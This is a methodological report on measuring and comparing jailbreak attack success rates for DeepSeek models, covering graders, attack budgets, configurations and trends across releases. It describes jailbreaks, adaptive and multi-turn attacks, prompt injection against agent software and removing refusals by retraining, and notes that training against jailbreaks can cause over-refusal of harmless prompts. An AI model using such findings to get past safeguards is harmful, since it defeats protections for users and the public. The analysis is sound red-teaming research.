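The benchmark starts from 264 harmful requests, 24 in each of 11 categories. Maple and colleagues sent these to eight open-weight models, first directly and then in versions reworked with known single-turn attacks. The attacks did not adapt to the models' replies. On average, the share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 points that they call the resilience gap. V4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Kimi K2.6 had negative gaps, while gpt-oss-120b had a positive gap of 3.3 points.

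A negative gap might be a sign of real strength, because a model trained to refuse anything that looks like a typical jailbreak is more likely to refuse a harmful request when a jailbreak is added. But some attacks disguise the request, and the model may reply harmlessly only because it can't work out what the request says. The grader may also have missed harmful replies that were themselves disguised. Maple and colleagues say they can't distinguish between these explanations from their results.

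Tong and colleagues found the same effect on a different benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 2.00% on direct requests to 0.27% with jailbreaks, and Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 also did better under attack. The MLCommons attacks were not obviously ill-suited to DeepSeek's models, since the team chose the attack settings by trying them on three models, including R1.

The weakest part of the evidence is the grader, an ensemble of language models. Maple and colleagues compared its verdicts with human judgements and found that it had marked 16.4% of the unsafe replies as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. At those error rates, a model that never gave an unsafe reply would still score 37.9%. The benchmark's averages of 11.08% and 18.65% are far below that, so the grader must have made errors at different rates on the full benchmark, perhaps because the human-labelled sample contained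 more borderline replies. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct V4 Pro's result.

The grader may also have wrongly flagged more of V4 Pro's replies to direct requests than to attacked ones, which alone could produce a negative gap. Maple and colleagues advise against treating their unsafe-reply rates as precise, though they consider the grader stable enough to rank models against one another. One person labelled most of the sample in this version, and the researchers plan to use a better grader and more human labels in the next.

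An average over many attacks also understates the effect of the strongest ones. Across the eight models, the two most successful types of attack produced unsafe replies about a third of the time, while several others did so only 12% to 15% of the time. V4 Pro could therefore have a negative gap overall and still be vulnerable to one type of attack. At least one fixed text, FAR.AI's public jailbreak, worked on it almost every time.

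### The August release and later models

FAR.AI and Superagent published their results before DeepSeek's general release of V4 Pro on 13 August 2026, so their rates are for the preview version. Fireworks AI, which hosts the model, tested the August version on CyberGym, a set of tasks about real software vulnerabilities. Its *DeepSeek V4 Pro is Redefining Security Agent Economics* reports no refusals in 840 tasks.

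Fireworks tested how well and how cheaply the model does security work of the kind a company's own security team would want, and it presents the absence of refusals as a selling point. Zero refusals in this test does not mean an ASR of 100%. The August release may still refuse requests that state a criminal purpose, as GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's assessment, and Fireworks' test can't show whether it does.

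*Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) reports on 14,560 runs of DeepSeek's agent software. The attacks were indirect prompt injections, as in CAISI's hijacking test, so the results are not jailbreak rates. One grader found that 5.6% of attacks fully succeeded and another found 5.3%. They differed more on partial successes, which they put at 2.0% and 7.3%.

V4 Pro's rates don't apply to V4 Flash or V4.1-Flash, which are different models. Cisco maintains a public leaderboard of single-turn and multi-turn results and says it will add models as developers release them. If it lists a newer DeepSeek model, readers would need to check details such as the version and reasoning mode, as with any score.

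## Checking whether two testers' rates can be compared

In May 2026 FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that a public jailbreak had worked on V4 Pro every time. In July the firm Superagent, in its study for Ubicloud, reported a success rate of 11% for a set of stored jailbreaks. Both testers reached the preview version through DeepSeek's own API, and DeepSeek didn't replace that version until August, so a change in the model is unlikely to explain the difference. Most of their other choices differed:

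| Choice | Superagent, 11% | FAR.AI, 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 from JailbreakBench | Weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, number not stated |
| Attack | Stored prompts that a program wrote for other models | One public text written for V3.2 |
| Attack budget | One run | Tries per request not stated |
| Grader | JailbreakBench's classifier, visible answer only | Not named |
| Target configuration | DeepSeek's API, no added system prompt or filters | DeepSeek's API |

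The choice of requests doesn't explain FAR.AI's 100% success rate, because V4 Pro refused all of them when FAR.AI asked directly. The grader probably doesn't explain much of it either. If FAR.AI used the same grader throughout, that grader could recognise refusals, since it counted no successes among the direct requests. It may have counted some replies with little useful content as successes, but FAR.AI also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability.

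The remaining explanation is the attack. Superagent's adaptive test is consistent with this, since nine of its 12 attempts succeeded on the same API, although it also counted harmful text in the reasoning trace as a success.

The 100% rate matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on V4 Pro's refusals, because it means at least one low-effort jailbreak works almost every time.

### Requests: the same list, and the same part of it

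Superagent also found that V4 Pro failed on 29.5% of HarmBench's text requests with no jailbreak. The 11% failure rate with jailbreaks is lower, but it comes from JailbreakBench's requests, so the two rates can't be used to measure the jailbreaks' effect.

Even two lists of direct requests can give very different results. In the same study, V4 Pro refused 70.5% of the HarmBench requests but about 98% of the StrongREJECT ones, making its failure rate about 18 times as high on HarmBench. Each benchmark came with its own grader, so the requests may not account for the whole difference.

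Lists differ partly because of their mix of subjects. Across the eight models that Maple and colleagues tested, the average rate of unsafe replies to direct requests ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. A test split equally between violent crimes and indiscriminate weapons would have given 2.6%, and one split equally between hate and sexual content would have given 19.0%. With jailbreaks, the same two tests would have given 17.3% and 19.7%. The mix mattered far more for direct requests, because jailbreaks had more refusals to overcome in the categories that models refused most often.

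Some requests on these lists are harmless, so a high success rate on such a list is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 supposedly forbidden requests from an earlier study, in which models had answered 31% to 52% of them without a jailbreak. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's usage policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline.

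They also object to comparing categories within a single test. Nobody has checked that a test's questions on crime are as hard to refuse as its questions on hate, so a model may do worse in one category only because the questions there were trickier. The objection applies to any claim that a DeepSeek model is especially weak in one area, unless other models did better in that area on the same test.

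A reader can check whether two rates are comparable by finding out which prompt list each tester used, and which part of it. If the lists differ but both testers publish results by category, the reader can compare the categories they share. This isn't possible if one tester used a private set and published no examples.

### Attack and budget: how many tries, and how the tester counted them

Suppose each try at a request has an independent 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is

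1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

For the same model and attack, a tester who stops after one try would report a 20% success rate, while a tester who allows ten would report 89%.

If a model's first-try rate is 20%, its rate after ten tries can be at most 89%, assuming that the tries are independent and each request's chance of success stays the same from try to try. The ten-try rate could also be as low as 20%, if the model always answers a fifth of the requests and never answers the rest. A one-try rate therefore can't be converted into a ten-try rate without knowing how the chance of success varies between requests.

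Chouldechova and colleagues saw this with two of Meta's older Llama 2 models. They sent the models 100 harmful requests, repeating each one 49 times under each of 49 combinations of sampling settings. The one-try rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

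In one published comparison, one attack scored 89% and another 31%. The first attack succeeded on a request if any of 392 replies was harmful, while the second had only one reply per request. If each reply had a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies would produce a success about 98% of the time. The comparison therefore can't show which attack is better.

Repeated attempts alone can produce much of the success that testers credit to a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests to the smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, with no jailbreak, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study succeeded on 88% with the same model and about as many tries. The two studies used different graders, so the five-point difference means little.

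Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. Llama 2 gave no harmful answers to 50 direct requests when they made each request once. When they made each request 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of them, according to a grader that followed StrongREJECT's criteria. Nguyen read the replies informally and estimated about 42%. A rate of zero on direct requests, such as FAR.AI's for V4 Pro, may therefore rise if the tester makes each request more times.

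*MultiBreak* (2026), a set of multi-turn jailbreaks, reports success rates after one, five and ten tries for five target models, including one from DeepSeek. After ten tries, every model's rate was above 88% with one grader and above 78% with another. If two testers report rates this way, their results can at least be compared at the same number of tries.

Attack setups can differ in more than the number of replies allowed. Nguyen and colleagues compared a fixed template with an automated rewriting attack on one model. The template scored 32% with one reply per request, and the rewriting attack scored 64% with five parallel searches of up to five rounds each. When they allowed the template five replies and cut the rewriting attack to a single search, the template's rate rose to 66% and the rewriting attack's fell to 16%. Cutting the searches also reduced the number of starting points, so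 the reversal can't be attributed to the number of replies alone.

#### Best prompt, any prompt or every attempt

When a tester uses several jailbreak prompts, the success rate also depends on how she combines their results. Suppose she tries three prompts on each of ten requests. The first works on requests 1 to 4, the second on 4 to 7 and the third on 7 to 10. Each prompt works on four of the ten requests, so the average rate is 40%. If she instead counts a request as broken when at least one prompt works on it, the rate is 100%.

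If the tester reports only her best prompt, which worked on four of the ten requests, the rate is 40%. If she counts a request as broken when any prompt works, the rate is 100%, because the three prompts together cover all ten requests. If she counts every attempt, the rate is 12 out of 30, or 40%. If all three prompts had worked on the same four requests, all three methods would have given 40%.

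Testers of DeepSeek's models have used all of these methods:

| Test | What counts towards the rate |
|---|---|
| Cisco on R1, January 2025 | A request, if any wording worked |
| CAISI on V4, July 2026 | A request, if the single best of 30 jailbreaks worked |
| FAR.AI on V4 Pro, May 2026 | Results for each jailbreak separately |
| Tong and colleagues on V3.2 | Probably every attempt, over five methods |

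Tong and colleagues' 9.60% for V3.2 and Cisco's 100% for R1 are for different models, so comparing them would tell us little even if the tests had otherwise matched. CAISI's result for V4 would have been higher, or at least no lower, if CAISI had counted an attack as successful whenever any of the 30 jailbreaks worked on a request.

The names researchers give these methods don't show how a rate was calculated. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, "Top-1" means any prompt in one well-known paper and the best prompt in another. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) uses the usual name, attack success rate, but divides by the number of attempts. A reader has to check the denominator and how the tester handled several results for one request.

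### Grader: what it counts, and how often it is wrong

Suppose a model really gives harmful answers to 20% of requests. The grader catches 95% of those answers but also flags 15% of the harmless replies. Out of 100 replies, it counts 19 of the 20 harmful ones and 12 of the 80 harmless ones, so the tester reports 31%. In general:

reported rate = share caught × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

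This grader would report a rate of 15% for a model that never gave a harmful answer, and 87% for one that gave harmful answers 90% of the time. It overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above. False alarms therefore inflate the results most for models that refuse well, and they are a weak explanation for rates as high as the 94% that CAISI reported for R1-0528.

If a tester publishes the grader's error rates, a reader can correct the reported success rate. For example, if the grader flags 95% of harmful replies and 15% of harmless ones, and the reported rate is 31%, the true rate is (31 − 15) ÷ (95 − 15) = 20%. But the error rates must come from similar replies by the same model, because graders make different mistakes on different models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the grader is right about 80% of each model's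 replies, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader flags 76% of the first model's harmful replies and 16% of its harmless ones, but 90% of the second model's harmful replies and 30% of its harmless ones.

Changing the grader can also reverse the order of two models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test in which grading by fixed rules produced attack success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the grader, the rates were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

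#### A reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless

Graders also differ in what they are meant to count as a success. The loosest ones count any reply that contains no stock phrase of refusal. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that put requests into less widely spoken languages, which scored 96.0% by this standard and 2.7% by a stricter one. When they read 50 of one model's replies, they found that in 31 the model had simply translated the request back into English.

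The results for DeepSeek's agent software in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* show how much a success rate can depend on what counts as a success. These are not jailbreak rates, but the same issue arises. One grader found an explicit refusal in 68.4% of runs. Counting every other run as a success would give a rate of 31.6%, while counting only full successes gives 5.6%. Counting both full and partial successes gives 7.6% with that grader and 12.6% with the other.

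Maple and colleagues give each reply two scores from 0 to 2, one for whether it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for whether it gives real help in carrying it out. In most categories, a reply that scores 2 on either scale is unsafe, so the unsafe rate includes replies that endorse a crime without explaining how to commit it. Nine people who rated the same 40 replies agreed closely on which were unsafe, with a reliability of 0.88, but agreed less on the two separate scores, at 0.54 and 0.63.

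Checking how each tester defines success helps show whether their rates can be compared. Even a single tester's definition can change, as CAISI's did between 2025 and 2026. For someone worried about real crimes, the most useful figure is the number of replies that give correct, usable detail, but few testers of DeepSeek's models have published it.

### Target configuration: weights, API or app

DeepSeek's models reach people in three main ways, which give an attacker different amounts of control:

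| Configuration | What the attacker controls | Filters around the model |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Everything, including the system prompt and the weights | Only those the operator adds |
| DeepSeek's API | The system prompt and the messages | An optional check, from November 2026 |
| DeepSeek's app or website | Normally only the messages | DeepSeek's own safety component |

DeepSeek's own figures for R1 give some idea of how much its risk control system matters. *DeepSeek-R1* reports an 85.9% rate of unsafe replies to jailbreaks for R1 alone, and a 79.8% rejection rate for R1 with the system. The first figure counts unsafe replies and the second counts rejections, so one shouldn't be subtracted from the other. If both cover the same jailbroken requests, at most 20.2% of them could have led to an unsafe reply with the system running, less than a quarter of the rate without it.

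DeepSeek rates R1's safety as moderate without the system, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and "superior" with it. No outside tester has confirmed these results, and DeepSeek has an obvious interest in the second one. But filters could plausibly have a large effect. Ubicloud cites a test in which Anthropic, also testing its own product, cut the jailbreak success rate on a Claude model from 86% to 4.4% by filtering the model's inputs and outputs.

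Success rates also depend on whether testers count requests that a filter blocks before the model sees them. If a filter blocks 40 of 100 requests, and the model refuses 40 and answers 20, the rate is 20% of all requests, which is the better guide to the whole service. Leaving out blocked requests, as Superagent did, would give 20 out of 60, or 33%, which is the better guide to the model itself. The exclusion made little difference to Superagent's results, because it removed only three requests, all for Kimi K2.6.

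System prompts and reasoning modes can matter as much as filters. In SPLX's test, a short system prompt raised V3.1's safety score from 12 to 90. In Conley and Chang's study, switching on reasoning lowered Grok 4.1 Fast's single-turn rate from 34.15% to 23.98% and its multi-turn rate by much more. Lakera's *DeepSeek-V3 Risk Report* (2025) gives the chat model V3 a risk score of 89.46 out of 100, but the score covers several kinds of application and several system-prompt defences, so it can't be compared with an ASR for V3 in any one setup.

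Two testers' rates can be usefully compared only if both attacked the same configuration, which should be the one the reader plans to use. For a company that puts V4 Pro behind its own filters, FAR.AI's 100% attack success rate shows that the model won't protect the company if the filters fail, but not how often an attack would get through both.

#### Why prompting gives only a lower bound for open weights

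CAISI pointed out that an attacker who can download a model can alter its weights until it stops refusing. She can then get answers to requests that no prompt in the test could break, as well as to those that prompting can break. The share of requests she can get answered is therefore at least as high as the true success rate of prompting, and possibly far higher.

Murphy and colleagues removed most of a distilled R1 model's refusals by training it further. They suspect that training with a jailbreak phrase works so well because it keeps attacking the same weak point. DeepSeek also warns that further training could compromise R1's protections.

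The lower bound is the true rate under prompting, which a lenient grader can overstate. In the example above, it would be the true rate of 20%, not the 31% the grader reported. The bound also assumes an attacker with the skill and hardware to retrain the model, and a model of V4 Pro's size requires more computing power than a laptop has.

The limitation matters less for a company running a chatbot. Its customers can send prompts but can't alter the weights, so the success rate of prompt-based attacks measures the threat the company faces. A low rate should only mildly reassure a government worried about criminals downloading the model.

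### Whether attack success rates can be compared at all

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many conclusions drawn from attack success rates have no sound basis. They compare such tests to medical trials. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years, and 40% of patients on the old one survive for three. A doctor could learn almost nothing about which drug is better from those rates, however many patients took part, because they cover different periods. They think comparing success rates after one try with success rates after 392 tries has the same fault.

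Comparing two testers' attack success rates is meaningful if the rates estimate comparable quantities, such as the chance of success within ten tries on the same kind of request, and the tests measure those quantities accurately. Using an identical procedure for every model doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a grader may make more mistakes on one model than on another. Narrow confidence intervals don't guarantee it either.

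Most comparisons between different testers' DeepSeek rates fail the first condition. Examples include comparing the 11% and 100% rates for V4 Pro, or Cisco's 100% for R1 with Tong and colleagues' 9.60% for V3.2.

The best argument for still using attack success rates is that many of these faults affect every model in a report alike, which is also why people usually prefer a single tester. With the grader from the example above, true rates of 20% and 40% become 31% and 47%. The second model looks one and a half times as vulnerable as the first instead of twice, but the order is right. Any grader that is more likely to flag a harmful reply than a harmless one will preserve the order, provided its error rates are the same for each model.

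Nguyen and colleagues' results support this. They tested three models with eight attacks and three graders, and averaging their published rates over the eight attacks gives:

| Model | Keyword grader | Trained classifier | StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 45% | 15% | 10% |
| Qwen3 8B | 74% | 18% | 23% |
| Vicuna 7B | 87% | 28% | 47% |

Llama 2's rate ranges from 10% to 45% depending on the grader, but the order of the models is the same in all three columns. The order of the attacks changes, and the Claude example shows that the order of the models can change too.

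*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the paper behind FAR.AI's ranking of models by the cost of a reliable jailbreak, similarly reports that other ways of estimating the cost changed the amounts but not the order. A jailbreak counts as reliable if it works on more than 75% of requests in at least one area of misuse. Maple and colleagues also rely on relative results, grading each model by comparing its unsafe rate with a reference model's. They acknowledge that this removes only the errors that all the models share.

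#### When the attack changes the order

Conley and Chang's study, in which single-turn and multi-turn attacks put 15 closed models in different orders, is a harder test for the argument about rankings. None of the models was from DeepSeek, but the question of whether one report's ranking can be trusted is the same. Nine of the models had these rates:

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
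| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was almost twice as vulnerable as Gemini 3 Pro on single prompts, but in conversations Gemini's rate was about nine times Nova's. Of the 36 possible pairs among the nine models, 13 change order between the two columns. The nine include every model whose rate changed by more than 15 points, so the share of pairs that change order would probably be lower across all 15 models.

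A ranking from single prompts is therefore a poor guide to which model will best resist attacks in a conversation, even when one team did all the testing. The two columns don't contradict each other, because they measure resistance to different attacks and a model can resist one kind well and the other badly. Using one column as evidence for the other breaks the first of Chouldechova and colleagues' conditions.

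The number of tries per request can also change which model looks worse. Suppose one model always answers the same 20% of requests and never answers the rest, while another has a 10% chance of answering any request on each try. After one try per request, the first model looks worse, at 20% against 10%. After ten independent tries, the first is still at 20%, but the second has reached 65%.

A report's ranking of models is good evidence within the class of attack, budget and configuration it tested, particularly when the differences are large. The evidence is stronger if the order stays the same under a different attack. In Superagent's study, V4 Pro had the worst result of the four models on both the stored jailbreaks and the adaptive attacks. Kimi K2.6 did slightly better than Nemotron 3 Ultra on the stored jailbreaks but worse on the adaptive attacks. V4 Pro's last place is therefore more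 reliable than the order of Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra.

Chouldechova and colleagues do not require comparability for tests meant to show that a weakness exists. For example, FAR.AI found that an old public jailbreak still worked on V4 Pro, which is useful for DeepSeek and its customers to know whatever other testers found with other methods.

### Testers who sell protection

Several of the firms that published these rates, including Cisco, SPLX and Enkrypt AI, sell products that test or protect AI systems. A high rate for a popular model is good advertising for those products. Ubicloud's study ends by recommending model-specific guardrails as a next step.

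This interest can affect a result even if nobody makes up a number. A firm chooses the configuration, and testing a model without a system prompt or filters makes the strongest case for buying filters. The firm also chooses what to publish. Suppose ten firms each try 50 random requests on a model with a true rate of 60%, and only the firm with the highest result issues a press release. Even if all ten count honestly, the published result would average about 71%.

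A firm's results for its own product deserve the most doubt. SPLX reports that its hardened prompt made V3.1 safer, but SPLX also wrote the prompt, chose the scenarios and defined the score.

A vendor's high rate can be accurate even though the vendor sells protection. CAISI, which sells none, reported 94% for R1-0528, and DeepSeek reported 85.9% for its own R1. Vendors have also published low rates, such as Superagent's 11% for V4 Pro and Cisco's 18.07% for V3.1 on single prompts. Dismissing every vendor's figure would therefore discard some of the evidence in DeepSeek's favour.

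Other testers have interests too. The MLCommons team includes employees of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and NVIDIA, and two of Google's Gemma models were among the eight it tested. If a tester publishes its requests, budget and grading rule, outsiders can check the result whatever the tester's motives. Failure to publish them is a better reason to doubt the result than the tester's line of business.

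## Judging whether susceptibility fell from one release to the next

Success rates from different testers are seldom comparable, so the evidence on whether DeepSeek's models became harder to jailbreak has to come from testers who tried more than one release. A valid comparison uses two releases that one tester attacked with the same method, and it compares direct requests and jailbreak attempts separately. The remaining questions are how large each change is and whether chance could have produced it.

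*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* is a good example of matching the attacks. For the overall comparison, the researchers pooled only the two kinds of attack they had run on all three targets. On those attacks, 2.72% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 did worst of the three, so a higher version number is not evidence of better resistance.

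Direct requests and jailbreaks need separate comparisons across releases, because the difference between their success rates, which Maple and colleagues call the resilience gap, can shrink without the model becoming less susceptible. Suppose an old release answers 10% of direct requests and 60% of jailbreaks, and a new one answers 40% and 60%. The gap shrinks from 50 points to 20, but the new release refuses fewer direct requests and resists jailbreaks no better. Maple and colleagues warn that a model with a weak baseline may show a smaller drop under attack, so they report both rates.

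Two releases could, by chance, each answer 47 of 50 requests even if their true rates differed by about nine points in either direction.

### The pairs that exist

CL Security Labs, a little-known testing outfit, reports attack success rates of 7.1% for R1 and 16.7% for the next release, R1-0528, and calls the newer version 2.4 times more vulnerable. The table lists this comparison with the other candidates.

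| Releases | Tester | Rates | What the pair can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, R1-0528, V3.1 | CAISI, 2025 | 94% for R1-0528 with a common jailbreak | R1-0528 was still very easy to jailbreak; the size of any change is unknown |
| R1, R1-0528 | CL Security Labs | 7.1%, then 16.7% | A possible rise, on weak evidence |
| R1, V3.1, V3.2-Exp | *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* | 80%, 90%, 70% with a literary framing | A possible fall, on very few prompts |
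| V3, R1 | Ying and colleagues | Direct: R1 higher. Jailbroken: V3 higher | Parallel chat and reasoning models, so no trend over time |
| V3.2, V4 Pro | FAR.AI | 100% for V4 Pro with a V3.2 jailbreak | A known weakness survived |
| V3.2, V3.2-Speciale | Tong and colleagues | Direct: 0.33% and 11.67%. Jailbroken: 9.60% and 45.33% | Variants of one generation, so no trend over time |

The rise that CL Security Labs reports may be due to chance. If it ran the same number of tests on each model, the smallest number that yields both percentages is 42, with 3 successes against R1 and 7 against R1-0528. Even with 84 tests per model, and therefore 6 and 14 successes, the difference would fall just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level.

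The literary attack was tested on the longest run of releases, but its success rate rose and then fell. Between R1 and V3.2-Exp the rate fell by ten points, or four prompts if the researchers used 40 on each model, a difference that chance could easily produce.

CAISI ran the best-matched comparison, but its written findings give a number only for R1-0528. The 95–100% range in Ticong's press report probably covers R1 and V3.1. If so, the attack success rate was one to six points lower for R1-0528 than for R1, then rose by a similar amount for V3.1. DeepSeek's susceptibility in August 2025 would then have been about the same as in January.

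The ranking of V3 and R1 reversed when Ying and colleagues added jailbreaks, so comparing the models only with or only without jailbreaks would have been misleading. DeepSeek found no such reversal in its own test.

The two V3.2 variants aren't successive releases either, but a tester who used Speciale to represent V3.2 would report a very different trend from one who used V3.2 itself. With jailbreaks, Tong and colleagues found rates of 4.0% to 14.4% for V3.2 across six kinds of harm, and 36.8% to 54.0% for Speciale, whose lowest rate was more than twice V3.2's highest.

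*Security Stress Test* gives no rate for V3.2, but FAR.AI's result still rules out a measured improvement on this one attack. The public jailbreak worked on V4 Pro every time, so its success rate against V3.2 on the same requests could not have been higher. The jailbreak was also written for V3.2, which should have given V4 Pro an advantage. None of the pairs covers the change from V4 Pro's preview to its August release.

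### From 100% for R1 to 11% for V4 Pro

Cisco reported a 100% attack success rate for R1 in January 2025, and Ubicloud published Superagent's figure of 11% for V4 Pro in July 2026. Taken alone, these two figures, the best known, would suggest a fall of 89 percentage points in a year and a half.

The two rates' confidence intervals are far apart, which seems to support a fall in susceptibility, but the intervals account only for chance in which requests the testers sampled, not for differences between the tests. Cisco ran a new search for attacks against R1, whereas Superagent reused old prompts written for other models, and the tests also used different requests and graders.

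Comparing rates from different tests can lead to conflicting conclusions about whether susceptibility changed, even if every rate is correct. Chang and colleagues measured a single-prompt rate of 18.07% for V3.1, and FAR.AI measured 100% for V4 Pro, which suggests a rise of about 82 percentage points. Comparing FAR.AI's rate with Cisco's, which was also 100%, suggests no change.

The 11% would be evidence about a trend only if someone sent the same 100 stored prompts to R1 and graded the replies the same way. If R1 answered 60 of them, DeepSeek has made large gains against old attacks, but if it answered 12, DeepSeek has made none. R1's weights are still available, so this experiment would be easy to run.

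Scores from different editions of the same benchmark may not be comparable. MLCommons published an average resilience gap of 19.8 points in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark and 7.57 in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this drop as direct evidence that models got safer, because the models, requests, attacks and grader all changed between editions. Several large models with small or negative gaps pulled the version 1.0 average down. The three smallest models averaged about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 figure.

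### The ceiling problem

An attack that succeeds nearly every time cannot register an improvement unless the improvement is enormous. Suppose an old release gives a harmful answer on 40% of tries and a new one on 10%, with each try independent and every request equally hard. The new release is plainly better, since an attacker now needs ten tries on average instead of two and a half. Whether a tester notices depends on how many tries she allows:

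| Tries per request | Old release | New release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 5 | 92% | 41% |
| 10 | 99.4% | 65% |
| 50 | 100% | 99.5% |

A tester who allows 50 tries would conclude that nothing had changed, while one who allows a single try would report that the success rate had fallen by three quarters. Both would be correct, and publishing all the results, with success rate plotted against the number of tries, would reconcile the two findings.

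Most of the alarming DeepSeek figures are at the top of such a curve. Attack success rates were 100% for R1 under Cisco's search, 94% for R1-0528 under CAISI's jailbreak, and at least 98% for V4 Pro under each of FAR.AI's three jailbreaks. These tests would not have revealed whether V4 Pro takes four times as much effort to break as R1 did, or a quarter as much.

Improvement is also hard to detect when the earlier release already answers very few of the test requests. In the test by Tong and colleagues, V3.2 answered one direct request in 300, so a later model could do only slightly better on that list.

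CAISI's July 2026 assessment includes the right kind of chart for this comparison, though it covers agent hijacking rather than jailbreaks. CAISI used an automated system to search for attacks and plotted the success rate of the best attack found so far against the number of candidates tried. It ran the search five times and showed the median and the spread, because a single search can find a strong attack early by chance. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. The final success rates alone might not have shown that order.

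FAR.AI's leaderboard avoids the ceiling on success rates by measuring cost, which has no upper limit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost of a reliable jailbreak differed more than a hundredfold across four models.

### The case for improvement, and the case against

The best evidence for improvement comes from direct requests. R1 gave unsafe replies to 62.2% of the direct requests in Ying and colleagues' English test. V3.2 later answered one in 300 on another list, and V4 Pro refused every direct request from FAR.AI. Different testers ran these tests, which breaks the first rule of the procedure, but direct requests involve no attack, so there are fewer ways for the tests to differ. The Chinese standard's political category does not explain R1's high rate, which ranged from 54.3% to 69.0% in the other three categories.

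However, V4 Pro failed on 29.5% of HarmBench's text requests in Superagent's study. Some of those requests concern copyright, but the failure rate is still too high to say that V4 Pro refuses direct requests in general, although it does refuse blatant ones.

Old jailbreaks also seem to work much less often than they did. In early 2025, several testers got harmful answers out of R1 with jailbreaks that had been public for a year or more. Superagent's stored prompts seldom worked on V4 Pro, and MLCommons' known attacks did no better than the same requests without a jailbreak. Training against published attacks would produce this pattern. Maple and colleagues note that such training can also make a model refuse harmless prompts that resemble a jailbreak, so part of the gain may have made the model less useful to ordinary users.

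The evidence against improvement comes mainly from tests with strong attacks. FAR.AI's three jailbreaks almost never failed on V4 Pro, and Superagent's adaptive agent succeeded in most of its attempts, though Superagent also counted harmful text in the reasoning trace as a success. CAISI's comparison shows no sign of a lasting improvement from R1 to V3.1. Published tests have found a working attack for every main release that has been tested hard.

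These two cases don't conflict, because they involve different attackers. Suppose 1,000 people want harmful help from a model: 900 ask plainly, 90 paste in an old jailbreak, and 10 have a current one. If the old release answers 40% of the first group, 70% of the second, and all of the third, it helps 433 people. If the new release answers 2%, 10%, and all, it helps 37. Casual misuse falls sharply, but the new release still helps all ten people with a current jailbreak, who are the most likely to be serious.

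The reduction also depends on the current jailbreak not spreading. If the 90 start using it, the new release helps 118 people, with no change in the model.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training makes harmful answers less likely without ruling them out, which would fit both halves of the evidence. More training would then make a harmful answer rarer on any one attempt, but a persistent or well-equipped attacker could still get one. Nguyen's team tested older and smaller models from other developers, so for DeepSeek this is a hypothesis that a proper retest could check.

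### A retest that could settle it

The obvious way to compare releases is to run every main release through the same test at the same time. Testers don't have to rely on old scores, because DeepSeek published weights for R1, R1-0528, V3.1 and both versions of V4 Pro, and reportedly for V3.2.

A tester comparing the six models should host them all herself, with no added filters. CL Security Labs found a breach rate of 0% for a 405-billion-parameter model on a shared service and 26.6% on a dedicated server from the same provider, and attributed the difference to the provider's filtering. A setup error could distort the comparison as much. To guard against this with GLM-5.2, CAISI first reproduced two benchmark scores that the developer had published. R1 always reasons before answering, so the main comparison should use the later models in thinking mode, with a separate run for non-thinking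 mode.

The tester must use the same requests for all six releases and should choose them without looking at how any one release handles them. Picking requests because R1 had answered them would make R1 look more susceptible than it is and every later model look like an improvement. The tester should also include some harmless requests, to detect a model that improves only by refusing more of everything.

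The attacks need a range of budgets, so that at least one falls between the floor and the ceiling for each release. Something like this would do:

| Attack | Budget for each request |
|---|---|
| Direct request | 1, 10 and 100 replies |
| Fixed public jailbreaks, the same texts for every release | 1 reply per text |
| Adaptive search, run afresh on each release | 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 queries |
| Multi-turn conversation | 5, 10 and 20 turns |

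Testers can compare releases by running the same attack texts on each one, which holds the input constant, or by searching for new attacks on each one with the same effort. They should not rank the releases using an attack developed on only one of them. MLCommons normally excludes from testing any model that was used to create or tune the attacks. Maple and colleagues tuned their attacks on three models, including R1, so adding R1 to their benchmark would probably make V4 Pro look more resistant relative to R1 than it is.

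One grader should mark all the replies without knowing which release produced them, and people should check a sample from each release. Checking only one or two models isn't enough, because Maple and colleagues found that human labels varied more between the models being labelled than between annotators. The choice of grader also matters. When CL Security Labs had judge models from three companies score the same 86 records, the results ranged from 41.9% to 67.1%.

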